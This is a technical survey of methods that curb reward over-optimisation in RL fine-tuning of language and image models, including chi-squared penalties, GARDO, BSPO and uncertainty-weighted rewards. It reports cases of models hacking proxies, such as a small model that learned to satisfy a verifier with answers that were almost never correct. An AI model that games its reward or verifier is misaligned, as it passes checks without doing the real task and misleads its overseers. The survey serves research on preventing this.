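In a small test, Moya and colleagues had a language model with half a billion parameters replace digits according to given rules, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

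The optimal policy under a KL penalty would have avoided that collapse without solving the problem. It keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded responses, so if the starting model reproduced the training mixture, about half of the accepted responses would be correct. Doing better requires information about correctness from outside the verifier. When Moya and colleagues checked a quarter of the accepted responses for true correctness and used the results to correct each update, 95.2% of the final responses were correct.

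### Chi-squared divergence

A different measure of distance can at least limit the harm from large errors on rare outputs. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π, ρ) = Σ ρ(y) · ( π(y) / ρ(y) − 1 )²

Chi-squared divergence grows with the probability ratio itself, while KL divergence grows with the ratio's logarithm. The shift from 50% to 70% and the exploit that scores 1,000 both have a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, but their chi-squared divergences are 0.16 and about 100.

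The chi-squared divergence also limits how much a policy can gain from errors in the reward. Let s be the standard deviation of the error over the reference model's outputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π − average error under ρ ≤ s · √χ²

In the exploit example s is 1, so the limit is 10, which is exactly how much the proxy reward rises. KL gives no such limit in terms of s. If the error were a million on a response with probability 10⁻¹², s would still be 1, but a gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats, while the chi-squared divergence would still be 100.

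### Penalising unfamiliar states

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to bound the true reward. They assume that the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward over the situations, or states, that the reference policy visits and the actions it takes there. After scaling both rewards by their standard deviations under the reference policy, they prove that

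gain in true reward ≥ ( 1 / r ) · [ gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The term (1 − r²) is the share of the proxy's variance that the true reward does not explain, and √χ² limits how much the policy can gain from that share. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have risen. The method therefore trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ².

Comparing the states that the trained and reference policies visit can reveal differences that comparing their actions misses, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions but drove blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that writes a single response, the two comparisons are equivalent.

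The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with each method at its best penalty coefficient; higher is better. For the language model, a larger reward model supplies the true reward.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on states and actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
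| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |

In glucose control, nearly all the benefit comes from comparing states instead of only actions, and the choice of divergence matters little. Chi-squared makes a large difference only in the tomato game. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the result does not establish an advantage.

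The method also has drawbacks. Nobody can calculate directly how often a policy visits each state, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network alongside the policy to estimate the divergence. Using the theorem to set the coefficient requires knowing the correlation with the true reward, which is unknown in practice. The bound does not apply to a policy that reaches states the reference never visits, and it does not guarantee that training will improve the true reward.

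Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the method protects only weakly against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. They derive the policy that does best in that worst case. After scaling the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, they subtract the square of the policy's average proxy reward from χ² before taking the square root, which removes the part of the divergence that the proxy gain accounts for. Their policies had better worst-case returns in all the environments they tested, but states that the reference policy never visits remain unconstrained.

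In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) also allow for errors in the reward, but they use KL only to track drift, not as a penalty.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies a chi-squared penalty to learning from a fixed set of human comparisons. It starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. At the penalised optimum, β · log(π/ρ) equals the reward up to a constant, so DPO adjusts the policy until differences in this quantity predict which response people preferred. The paper replaces log(π/ρ) with π/ρ + log(π/ρ), which corresponds to penalising chi-squared and KL together.

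This small change lowers the limit on how much more likely any response can become. If rewards span a range R, the limit is roughly 1 + R/β times the reference probability, compared with exp(R/β) times for KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 times and about 22,000 times.

An example from Huang and colleagues shows why this matters when data are scarce. Half the time, the reference model gives a safe response that earns a reward of 0.5. Two rare responses each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One earns 1, and the other earns 0, as do all remaining responses. The data may contain neither rare response, so the learner may mistake the bad one for the good one. If it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL optimum gives the bad response 60% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.20. The optimum with a chi-squared penalty gives it 3% of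 the time and earns 0.47. Tuning β narrows the gap to about 0.42 against 0.48, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β makes DPO competitive.

The paper's main theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy. The shortfall is at most of order √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the reference model's responses cover the other policy. The trained policy therefore does about as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's guarantee depends instead on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

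They tested the method by training a billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to a baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | With chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

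At the standard setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is within the margin of error. The large gaps appear when β is too small or training runs too long, so the method mainly protects against poor settings. The comparison also somewhat favours the method, because the same β gives a heavier penalty when it multiplies two divergences instead of one. Even so, four passes at β = 0.05 made the summaries worse.

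The guarantee requires a well-chosen β, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the best one from the data. The error bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee when people's preferences are inconsistent and no single reward function explains them.

Chi-squared also holds back good responses that are rare under the reference model. In the earlier two-response example, the better response has a reference probability of 0.01. At β = 0.1, its probability rises to 0.996 under KL, but only to 0.087 with chi-squared added. A developer can compensate by lowering β. The better response reaches 60% with a β of 0.2 under KL and about 0.0155 under the combined penalty. With these settings, a response with a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 3, where all others earn 0, would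 reach 77% under KL and 0.02% under the combined penalty. The combined penalty therefore protects well against a mistaken reward of 3, but the policy will almost never give the response even if the reward is correct.

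## Can the penalty be limited to samples whose reward is doubtful?

In principle, a trainer who knew which rewards were false could penalise only those samples and let the model learn freely from the rest. The most direct attempt is GARDO, a method for image generators. Models trained with it learn about as fast as those trained without a penalty and keep much more of the starting model's picture quality. But GARDO combines the selective penalty with two other changes, and its published experiments don't show how much the selection itself contributes.

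### What a perfect gate would achieve

He and colleagues, who designed GARDO, start from the closed-form optimal policy. If the reference model gives two pictures the same probability, the proxy reward alone determines which one this policy favours. This is harmful only when the proxy ranks the two in the wrong order. They conclude that only samples with a false proxy reward need the penalty, and that penalising the others just slows learning.

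The earlier example with an excellent response and an exploit shows how much a trainer could gain from limiting the penalty. Both responses have a reference probability of 0.01 and a proxy reward of 1, while every other response gets a reward of 0. A uniform penalty with β = 0.25 gives each of the two a final probability of 26%. If the trainer instead subtracts the penalty only from the exploit's reward, the exploit's effective reward drops below the excellent response's as soon as the exploit becomes more common than it was in the reference model. Training then reduces the exploit's probability back to 1%, and the excellent response ends at 99%.

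The gate helps less when the proxy rates the exploit above every honest response. With a proxy reward of 1.5, the exploit ends at 7% at β = 0.25, compared with 73% under a uniform penalty. At β = 0.1, the exploit still takes over completely, even though the gate correctly identifies it.

Mistakes about which samples are doubtful also do more harm with a gate. If the gate flags the excellent response instead of the exploit, their probabilities swap, and the policy gives the exploit 99% of the time. If it flags neither, the policy gives each 50% of the time. In this example, a uniform penalty always does worse than a good gate and better than one that flags the wrong response.

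The argument also leaves out the uniform penalty's role in preserving qualities that the reward doesn't measure, such as a clean background behind four correctly counted giraffes. A gate that exempts pictures with accurate rewards removes that protection from them.

### How GARDO picks the doubtful samples

False rewards can't be observed directly, so GARDO looks for pictures that the proxy ranks much higher than other reward models do. The idea comes from reinforcement learning with ensembles, where several networks learn the same quantity from different resamplings of the data, and disagreement among them signals an unfamiliar input. Training such an ensemble for a large image generator would take too much computation, so GARDO uses two existing, lightweight models, Aesthetic and ImageReward, whose scores do not contribute to the reward.

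Different models score on different scales, so GARDO converts each score to a win rate: the number of other pictures in the batch that a picture beats, divided by the batch size. The uncertainty score is then

U = win rate under the proxy − average win rate under the two auxiliary models

Here is an invented batch of five pictures of a storefront sign, where the proxy measures how accurately the picture renders the text.

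| Picture | Text accuracy | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Proxy win rate | Average auxiliary win rate | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| C | 0.8 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| E | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Picture A has the most accurate text, but both auxiliary models rank it last, so its score is by far the highest. If the gate selects one picture in five, only A incurs the KL penalty. Picture B also has a high proxy reward, but the auxiliary models rate it highly too, so training can make it more likely without a penalty.

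In the experiments, the policy generates 24 pictures for each prompt, and the gate initially selects the 10% with the highest scores, or two or three pictures. These receive a penalty with β = 0.04. The gate does not change their advantage, so the reward still pushes the policy to make a flagged picture more likely, while the penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model.

Because win rates are relative, the gate can't detect a fault shared by the whole batch. If every picture develops the same blurred background, the auxiliary models may score them all lower, but the ranking, and therefore U, can stay the same. The gate also selects its share of pictures even when none of them has an inflated reward.

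### Adjusting the share

GARDO changes the share of samples it penalises during training. It stores the batch averages of U from the last 20 rounds. If the current average is above the highest stored value, it multiplies the share by 1.1, and if it is below the lowest, by 0.9. This is meant to penalise more samples when rewards become less trustworthy.

The rule as published can't do this, because the average of U hardly depends on how trustworthy the rewards are. In a batch without ties, the win rates add up to the same total under every model, so the average of U is exactly zero, as in the table, however much the models disagree.

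Only ties can change the average of U. Suppose the proxy is a right-or-wrong rule and the auxiliary scores have no ties. In a group of 24 pictures, the average of U is about −0.23 when half of them succeed and −0.48 when all of them do. The average therefore falls as the policy nears a perfect success rate, so the penalty tends to apply to fewer samples late in training, when over-optimisation is more likely. The effect may have been small in practice, since He and colleagues report that the share of penalised samples stayed around 10%.

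### Resets and diversity weighting

GARDO's second component resets the reference model to a copy of the current policy whenever the KL loss exceeds 0.0001, or after 100 gradient steps at the latest. A run of 2,000 steps therefore has at least about 20 resets, and the penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since the last reset.

Resetting the reference model weakens the gate because the divergence returns to zero, so even a flagged sample incurs no penalty at first. In the two-response example, the exploit gains some probability before the penalty becomes strong enough to stop it, and a reset makes that higher probability the new baseline. With very frequent resets, the exploit and the excellent response would both end near 50%, as they would without a penalty.

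The third component favours unusual pictures. GARDO uses DINOv3, an image-recognition network, to convert each picture to a list of numbers, then measures the cosine distance d between that list and its nearest neighbour in the group. It multiplies positive advantages by d and leaves negative ones unchanged, so being unusual helps a picture only if it also scored above average.

He and colleagues say this amplifies the rewards of diverse pictures, but the printed formula shrinks them. The starting model's pictures for the same prompt are 21.84 apart on average, apparently in hundredths. The nearest neighbour is closer than that, so a typical positive advantage shrinks to about a fifth of its size or less. The formula still favours distinctive pictures over near-duplicates, but it also makes negative advantages count for much more than positive ones.

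### GARDO's results

The baselines are the runs described earlier, with a uniform penalty and with no penalty. The next table gives GARDO's own results with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

| Training | Steps | Task score | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
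| Text rendering, without diversity weighting | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Text rendering, full method | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Text rendering, full method | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| GenEval, without diversity weighting | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval, full method | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |
| GenEval with DiffusionNFT, full method | 400 | 0.95 | 22.59 | 29.2 | 12.17 | 14.57 |

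GARDO's task scores match those of the unpenalised runs after the same number of steps, while runs with the uniform penalty reached only 0.86 on text rendering and 0.81 on GenEval. GARDO also avoids most of the damage from over-optimisation. On GenEval, its final HPSv3 score was 9.27, compared with 6.91 without a penalty.

The DiffusionNFT result is the strongest. After 400 steps, GARDO scored 0.95 on the task and 12.17 on HPSv3, compared with 0.72 and 11.51 for the uniform penalty. GARDO's diversity score was also slightly higher, though still a third below the starting model's.

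In the counting test, GARDO and the unpenalised model both scored 0.77 on one to nine objects. GARDO drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, compared with 28% for the unpenalised model, and eleven objects 18% of the time, compared with 15%.

He et al. also trained Flux.1-dev, an image generator with 12 billion parameters, using the preference score HPSv2 as the reward. GARDO again learned faster than GRPO with a uniform penalty, and it did better on metrics that were not part of the reward.

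Since GARDO already needs two extra reward models, a developer might instead add their scores to the reward. He and colleagues tried this without a penalty, weighting text accuracy at 0.8 and each of the other two scores at 0.1. Text accuracy improved much more slowly than with GARDO. That is a drawback if accuracy is the main goal, but text accuracy alone can't show which method gives better pictures.

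### How much of the gain comes from the gate?

Some of the measures that He and colleagues call unseen are not fully independent of the method. Aesthetic and ImageReward scores determine which pictures the gate penalises, and the diversity weighting and the diversity score both use DINOv3. GARDO doesn't maximise Aesthetic or ImageReward directly, but good results on them are weaker evidence than good results on PickScore, CLIPScore or HPSv3.

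The uniform penalty scored higher than GARDO on HPSv3 in both GRPO comparisons, with 10.17 against 9.27 on GenEval and 9.89 against 9.75 on text rendering. It also scored slightly higher on PickScore. However, the uniformly penalised models had learned less of the task, and their quality might have fallen if they had been trained until they matched GARDO's task scores.

Flow-GRPO's uniformly penalised run reached 0.95 on GenEval. Relative to the run's own starting model, the Aesthetic score fell by 0.14 and ImageReward rose by 0.16. In GARDO's run, Aesthetic rose by 0.02 and ImageReward by 0.12. Neither method is clearly better on these figures, so with GRPO, GARDO's main advantage may be speed.

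Part of that speed may come from a lighter penalty overall. A coefficient of 0.04 on a tenth of the samples averages 0.004 per sample, less than half the 0.01 in the uniform runs, and the resets reduce the penalty further. A run with a uniform β of 0.004 would help test this, as would a run that applied β = 0.04 to a random tenth of the samples. If random selection worked as well as selection by uncertainty score, the score would be adding nothing.

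It is also unclear how GARDO scales its rewards. The uniformly penalised GRPO runs do not divide by the group's standard deviation, but GARDO's published algorithm does. If the GARDO runs did too, that alone would have made the reward considerably stronger relative to the penalty.

The only ablation removes the diversity weighting and keeps both the gate and the resets. On GenEval, that version recovered about 60% of the HPSv3 score that unpenalised training had lost, and the full method recovered about 85%. On text rendering, the partial version recovered about two thirds of the loss and the full method recovered all of it. Diversity weighting therefore accounts for a substantial part of the protection, but the ablation does not separate the effects of the gate and the resets.

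Exempting most samples from the penalty is also unlikely to explain the gain in counting on its own. The unpenalised run, which exempts every sample, did worse than GARDO, so GARDO must benefit from something else, most plausibly the diversity weighting. In a toy experiment by He and colleagues, diversity weighting alone let a small model find a high-reward cluster that the reference model rarely produced.

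He and colleagues report one run per setting, so random variation could explain the smaller differences. *ExploreNet: Learning Where to Explore in Diffusion GRPO* (2026) reports three Flow-GRPO runs that differed only in their random seed and ended with HPSv3 scores of 8.31, 8.31 and 8.01. Using that spread of 0.30 as a rough guide, GARDO's deficit of 0.14 on text rendering could easily be chance. The deficit of 0.90 on GenEval and the gain of 0.66 from diversity weighting look real, although the spread might be different in GARDO's setting.

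### An independent test

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, ran GARDO as a baseline for a competing method that rewards diversity. They trained two image generators on two preference scores, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. The uniform penalty was very light, at β = 0.001. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a model produces.

| Model and reward | Reward, no penalty | Reward, uniform penalty | Reward, GARDO | Vendi, uniform penalty | Vendi, GARDO |
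|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PickScore | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.618 | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 | 0.541 | 0.596 | 0.647 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 0.735 | 0.741 | 0.854 | 39.1 | 43.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2 | 0.772 | 0.791 | 0.822 | 35.7 | 31.7 |

In all four settings, GARDO earned a higher proxy reward than both the uniform penalty and training without a penalty. The first result supports the claim about learning speed. The second means that a lighter penalty can't fully explain GARDO's gains here either.

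The results on diversity are mixed. GARDO's Vendi score was higher than the uniform penalty's in two settings and lower in the other two. GARDO did better in all four on a different measure, based on how similar the pictures look to people. A second evaluation used more prompts and compared the pictures with the starting model's. GARDO's were closer than the uniform penalty's for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but further away for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

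These experiments don't test whether GARDO prevents over-optimisation, because the only quality score is the reward itself. They also use a single training seed. They do give some reassurance that GARDO learns quickly when another team uses it, and that team had no incentive to exaggerate its performance.

### Other ways to choose the samples

Later methods for image generators also treat samples differently, but they choose them by reward or advantage instead of by disagreement between models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, scale the penalty by each picture's own reward:

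β for this picture = β · reward, with rewards between 0 and 1

A failed picture incurs no penalty, so the model can change freely to correct it, while a perfect one incurs the full penalty. The paper notes the similarity to GARDO, but its rule treats every high reward as suspect, including rewards that other models would confirm. The rule needs no auxiliary models, and the reference is the original pretrained model throughout.

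This rule also works as a schedule. If the average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.9 during training, the average penalty coefficient triples. In an ablation, the scaled penalty sped up learning with little visible loss of quality. As with GARDO, a lighter average penalty could explain part of the speed-up.

The full method of Zhu and colleagues reached 0.93 on GenEval. Compared with the starting model, its Aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.44 and its PickScore from 22.34 to 22.48. Several other components contributed, including a stronger reference, which used the pretrained model's predictions with classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. The results show that a penalty against a fixed model can vary from sample to sample and still preserve quality without resets.

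Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Anchors Shift the Target*, use the sign of the advantage to decide which samples to penalise. They study methods that add noise to a finished picture and train the model to predict the direction leading back to it. If the picture has a positive advantage, training moves the prediction towards this target. If the advantage is negative, training pushes the prediction away, and the push grows with the distance from the target, so training can become unstable.

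Existing methods prevent this by also pulling the prediction towards v, the prediction of a recent copy of the policy. If that pull has weight w, the prediction for a good picture settles at

(a · u + w · v) / (a + w)

With a and w both equal to 0.5, the model moves only halfway to the target. The pull is meant to control bad samples, but it also limits what the model learns from good ones. Cao and colleagues therefore set w to zero for positive advantages and to −a for negative ones, which keeps the push from a bad sample constant. This improved the trade-off between reward and picture quality in their experiments on composition, text rendering and human preferences.

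Cao and colleagues' gate solves a different problem from GARDO's. It restrains low-reward samples because they make training unstable. An exploit usually has a high reward, so the gate would not restrain it. To limit long-term drift, Cao and colleagues add a separate penalty against the frozen pretrained model and apply it to every sample.

### Lowering the reward instead

Several methods for language models lower the reward when it is doubtful and keep the KL penalty uniform. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes one such method, uncertainty-weighted optimisation. Several reward models score each response, and the policy receives the average score minus a multiple of the variance of the scores. A response that gets a mistakenly high score from only one model therefore loses much of its reward.

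*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) needs only one reward model, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single score. The trainer estimates the uncertainty u by comparing this distribution with those of recent responses, and uses r − λ · u as the reward, where λ sets the weight on the uncertainty.

The size of the deduction can also depend on β. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats the reward as a random variable and asks which single number should replace it in the KL-penalised objective. One natural way of averaging over the uncertainty turns out to raise the reward. If the reward is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is μ + σ²/(2β). The pessimistic counterpart is

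μ − σ² / (2β)

With a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and β = 0.25, the optimistic value is 1.5 and the pessimistic value is 0.5. The deduction from the mean grows as β shrinks, so the reward provides more protection when the KL penalty is weaker.

In the two-response example, suppose the exploit has this uncertainty and the excellent response has none. Lowering the exploit's reward to 0.5 reduces its final probability from 26% to 5% at β = 0.25, while the excellent response rises from 26% to 34%. A perfect gate would raise the excellent response to 99%. Lowering the reward therefore restrains the exploit but removes little of the uniform penalty's effect on good responses.

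However, the deduction has an advantage over GARDO's gate. It applies from the first step and does not depend on how far the policy has moved, so resetting the reference cannot cancel it.

### Errors that every model shares

Methods that look for disagreement between reward models miss errors that the models share. For example, several reward models trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons would probably all learn the bias towards long summaries. They would all score an overlong summary too highly, so the variance between their scores would be small and the policy would keep nearly all of the false reward.

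GARDO's models are less alike, which helps with this problem, but they can also disagree when none of them is wrong. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each image reward usually measures one aspect of a picture, such as its beauty or its match to the prompt. A plain photograph of a correctly spelled sign can rightly rank high on text accuracy and low on Aesthetic. The gate would still flag it, and the penalty would hold back learning from an accurate picture.

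Conversely, a picture passes the gate if none of the three models measures its faults, or if the auxiliary models score those faults highly. If Aesthetic and ImageReward both give higher scores to over-saturated colours, a policy can learn to produce them without raising U. A uniform penalty would restrain that change at least a little.

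## Can the penalty be limited to certain tokens?

A language model chooses one token at a time, so a trainer can restrain some choices and leave the rest free. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) discourages tokens that would be unlikely in the reward model's training data, and its designers tested directly whether it reduces over-optimisation. Several other methods keep the KL penalty but apply it mainly to tokens the model is confident about. Their designers measured accuracy and response length, which show little about over-optimisation.

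### Staying within the reward model's data

Dai, Chen and colleagues introduced BSPO in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They argue that a reward model is reliable on text like its training data, and that a response's distance from the reference model is a poor guide to whether it resembles that data. BSPO therefore learns b(a|s), the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training responses.

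BSPO uses this distribution to change the value of each token. The value Q(s, a) is the total reward the policy can expect if it writes token a after text s and then continues as usual. Reinforcement learning normally calculates it with the Bellman equation, which adds the immediate reward to the average value of the next token. BSPO applies that equation only to tokens that occur in the data:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ] if b(a|s) > 0

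Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise

Here s′ is the text with token a added, a′ is the next token drawn from the policy, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Q_min is r_min/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the lowest possible reward at every step forever. A token is supported if b(a|s) > 0.

Dai and colleagues prove that repeated updates with this rule converge to a single set of values. Every unsupported token then has the minimum value, and no supported token has more than its ordinary value. A supported token can have less, because the policy may later write an unsupported one. If the policy now switches to choosing the highest-valued token at every step, it writes only supported tokens. Supported tokens then have exactly their ordinary values, so the rule no longer affects the choice among them. The policy keeps improving until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

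"Best" here means best by the proxy reward, since the true reward does not appear in the theorems. If the reward model gives higher scores to long summaries and its training data contain long summaries, BSPO does not correct that bias.

The proofs also assume an idealised setting in which the trainer knows every value exactly and b is exactly zero for unsupported tokens, whereas a neural network gives every token some probability. The convergence proof also assumes that the policy can still reach every possible text. But the update in question makes the policy always choose its top token, so the policy reaches only one response per prompt.

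### How BSPO decides what is outside

To estimate b, Dai and colleagues train the reward model to predict both the score and the next token. A reward model is usually a language model in which a scoring layer replaces the original output layer. Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train them together, with a weight of 0.01 on next-token prediction. This barely changed the reward model's accuracy and added little computation.

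A token counts as unsupported if its predicted probability is below 0.0001, and the trainer then uses a value of −15 for it. Thresholds from 0.0001 down to 0.000001 all prevented over-optimisation. The policy improved more slowly at 0.001, which may exclude good tokens, and at 0.0000001, which may let bad ones through. The choice of −15 mattered little, since values from −10 to −25 gave similar training curves when the lowest reward was −10.

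The test checks each token separately, so a response can pass even if it is extremely unusual as a whole. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.001, every token is supported, but the full response has a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰.

The implementation with PPO also weakens the rule. PPO's value model scores texts instead of individual tokens, so BSPO gives the −15 to any text that has just ended in an unsupported token. Once a supported token follows, the value returns to normal. If the normal value is 2, the estimated value falls by 17 at the unsupported token and rises by 17 at the next one. PPO's usual advantage estimate also counts later gains, commonly with a weight of 0.95 for the next step. The unsupported token's advantage is therefore about −17 + 0.95 · 17, or −0.85, a much milder deterrent than in theory.

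### A choice between three tokens

Suppose the accurate answer to a user's question is "Partly". The reference model begins its reply with "Yes" 98% of the time, "Partly" 1% of the time and an emoji 1% of the time. The reward model was trained on many replies that begin with "Yes" or "Partly" but none that begin with an emoji, and it mistakenly gives the emoji the highest value. The table shows the optimal policy under each rule, with β = 0.25 where there is a KL penalty.

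| First token | Reference probability | In the reward data? | Value from the reward model | Uniform KL penalty | BSPO alone | BSPO and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 98% | yes | 0 | 18% | 0% | 64% |
| "Partly" | 1% | yes | 1 | 10% | 100% | 36% |
| Emoji | 1% | no | 1.5 | 73% | 0% | 0% |

No uniform β makes "Partly" more likely than the emoji, because the two are equally common under the reference model and the emoji has the higher value. At β = 1, the policy gives the emoji 4% of the time and "Partly" 3%. At β = 0.1, it gives the emoji 99% of the time. BSPO removes the emoji and lets the policy learn "Partly" freely. The last column is relevant because the published algorithm also includes a KL term, which Dai and colleagues consider compatible with their rule.

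BSPO does badly if a good token is missing from the data. Suppose the data contained replies that begin with an emoji but none that begin with "Partly". A policy trained with BSPO alone would start with the emoji every time, while one trained with the uniform penalty would still start with "Partly" 10% of the time.

### Does support predict the reward model's accuracy?

Dai and colleagues checked whether the reward model is less accurate on unsupported responses. They took responses that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training, paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt, and used a gold reward model to label the better one. The proxy reward model's preference matched the label on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses, about the same as on its test set, and on 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50%. Two more runs with different random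 seeds gave 71.56% and 74.81% for supported responses, and 62.25% and 59.01% for unsupported ones.

The gap is consistent, but unfamiliar tokens may not cause all of it. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had also spent longer learning to exploit the proxy reward model. That would lower the proxy's accuracy whatever tokens the responses contained. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would separate the two effects. The proxy is also wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, so a policy that stays within the data still has errors to exploit.

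### BSPO against a KL penalty

In the main experiments, the 8-billion-parameter gold model relabelled 30,000 preference pairs. Dai and colleagues trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on these pairs, then trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, against each proxy. They compared BSPO to PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty on every token, two methods that combine four reward models, and a method that caps the proxy reward.

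Most of the other methods over-optimised. With BSPO, the proxy and gold rewards both kept rising for all three proxies, and the gold reward ended highest. The number of unsupported tokens per response stayed low with BSPO but rose sharply in the runs that over-optimised.

Dai and colleagues also tried several coefficients for the KL penalty. The penalised policies began to over-optimise while still fairly close to the reference model, but BSPO's gold reward kept rising at greater distances. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that changing β did not move the reward–KL frontier. BSPO does seem to move it, which suggests that BSPO does more than slow the policy down.

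The evidence on learning speed is weaker. Dai and colleagues plot both rewards during training but do not calculate how many samples each method needs to reach a given gold reward. Their results support the claim that their method reaches a higher final reward, but only indirectly support the claim that it learns faster.

Part of the comparison was repeated with GPT-4o in place of the gold model, to imitate human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose each trained policy's output over the starting model's.

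| Training | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO, lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO was the only method that kept improving, but this test did not include a KL penalty. All of these results come from BSPO's designers, though another team has since used the method as a baseline. Dai and colleagues note that BSPO can't correct a reward model that learned the wrong preferences, and that a prompt unlike any in the reward data may have no supported response.

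### Freeing the tokens the model is unsure of

The remaining methods use the familiar KL penalty and vary its weight from token to token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight it by the reference model's certainty. They measure certainty through entropy, which is zero when a model gives one token all the probability and highest when it considers every token equally likely:

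certainty = 1 − entropy / maximum entropy

weight on the token's penalty = certainty^k

They tested this on addition. They first taught an 85-million-parameter model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to train it on eight-digit numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct sum and 0 otherwise. The model often failed at a few critical tokens, for example by closing a list of digits after the seventh instead of writing a comma and continuing. A mistake at one of these tokens always led to a wrong answer.

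The reference model's certainty was about 0.13 lower at the critical tokens than elsewhere, where it was nearly 1. With k = 150, a token with a certainty of 0.87 has a weight of less than a billionth, while one with a certainty of 0.9999 has a weight of 0.985. The policy can therefore learn to write the comma with almost no penalty while the rest of its format stays fixed.

In the main comparison, this policy clearly outperformed one trained with a uniform penalty. Under the uniform penalty, the probability of the right critical token often fell back to its initial level. In a second experiment, which averaged nine random seeds for each value of k, Vassoyan and colleagues found only a slight improvement for k between 10 and 500, with wide error margins. At k = 10,000, which removes much of the penalty even from confident tokens, performance fell drastically.

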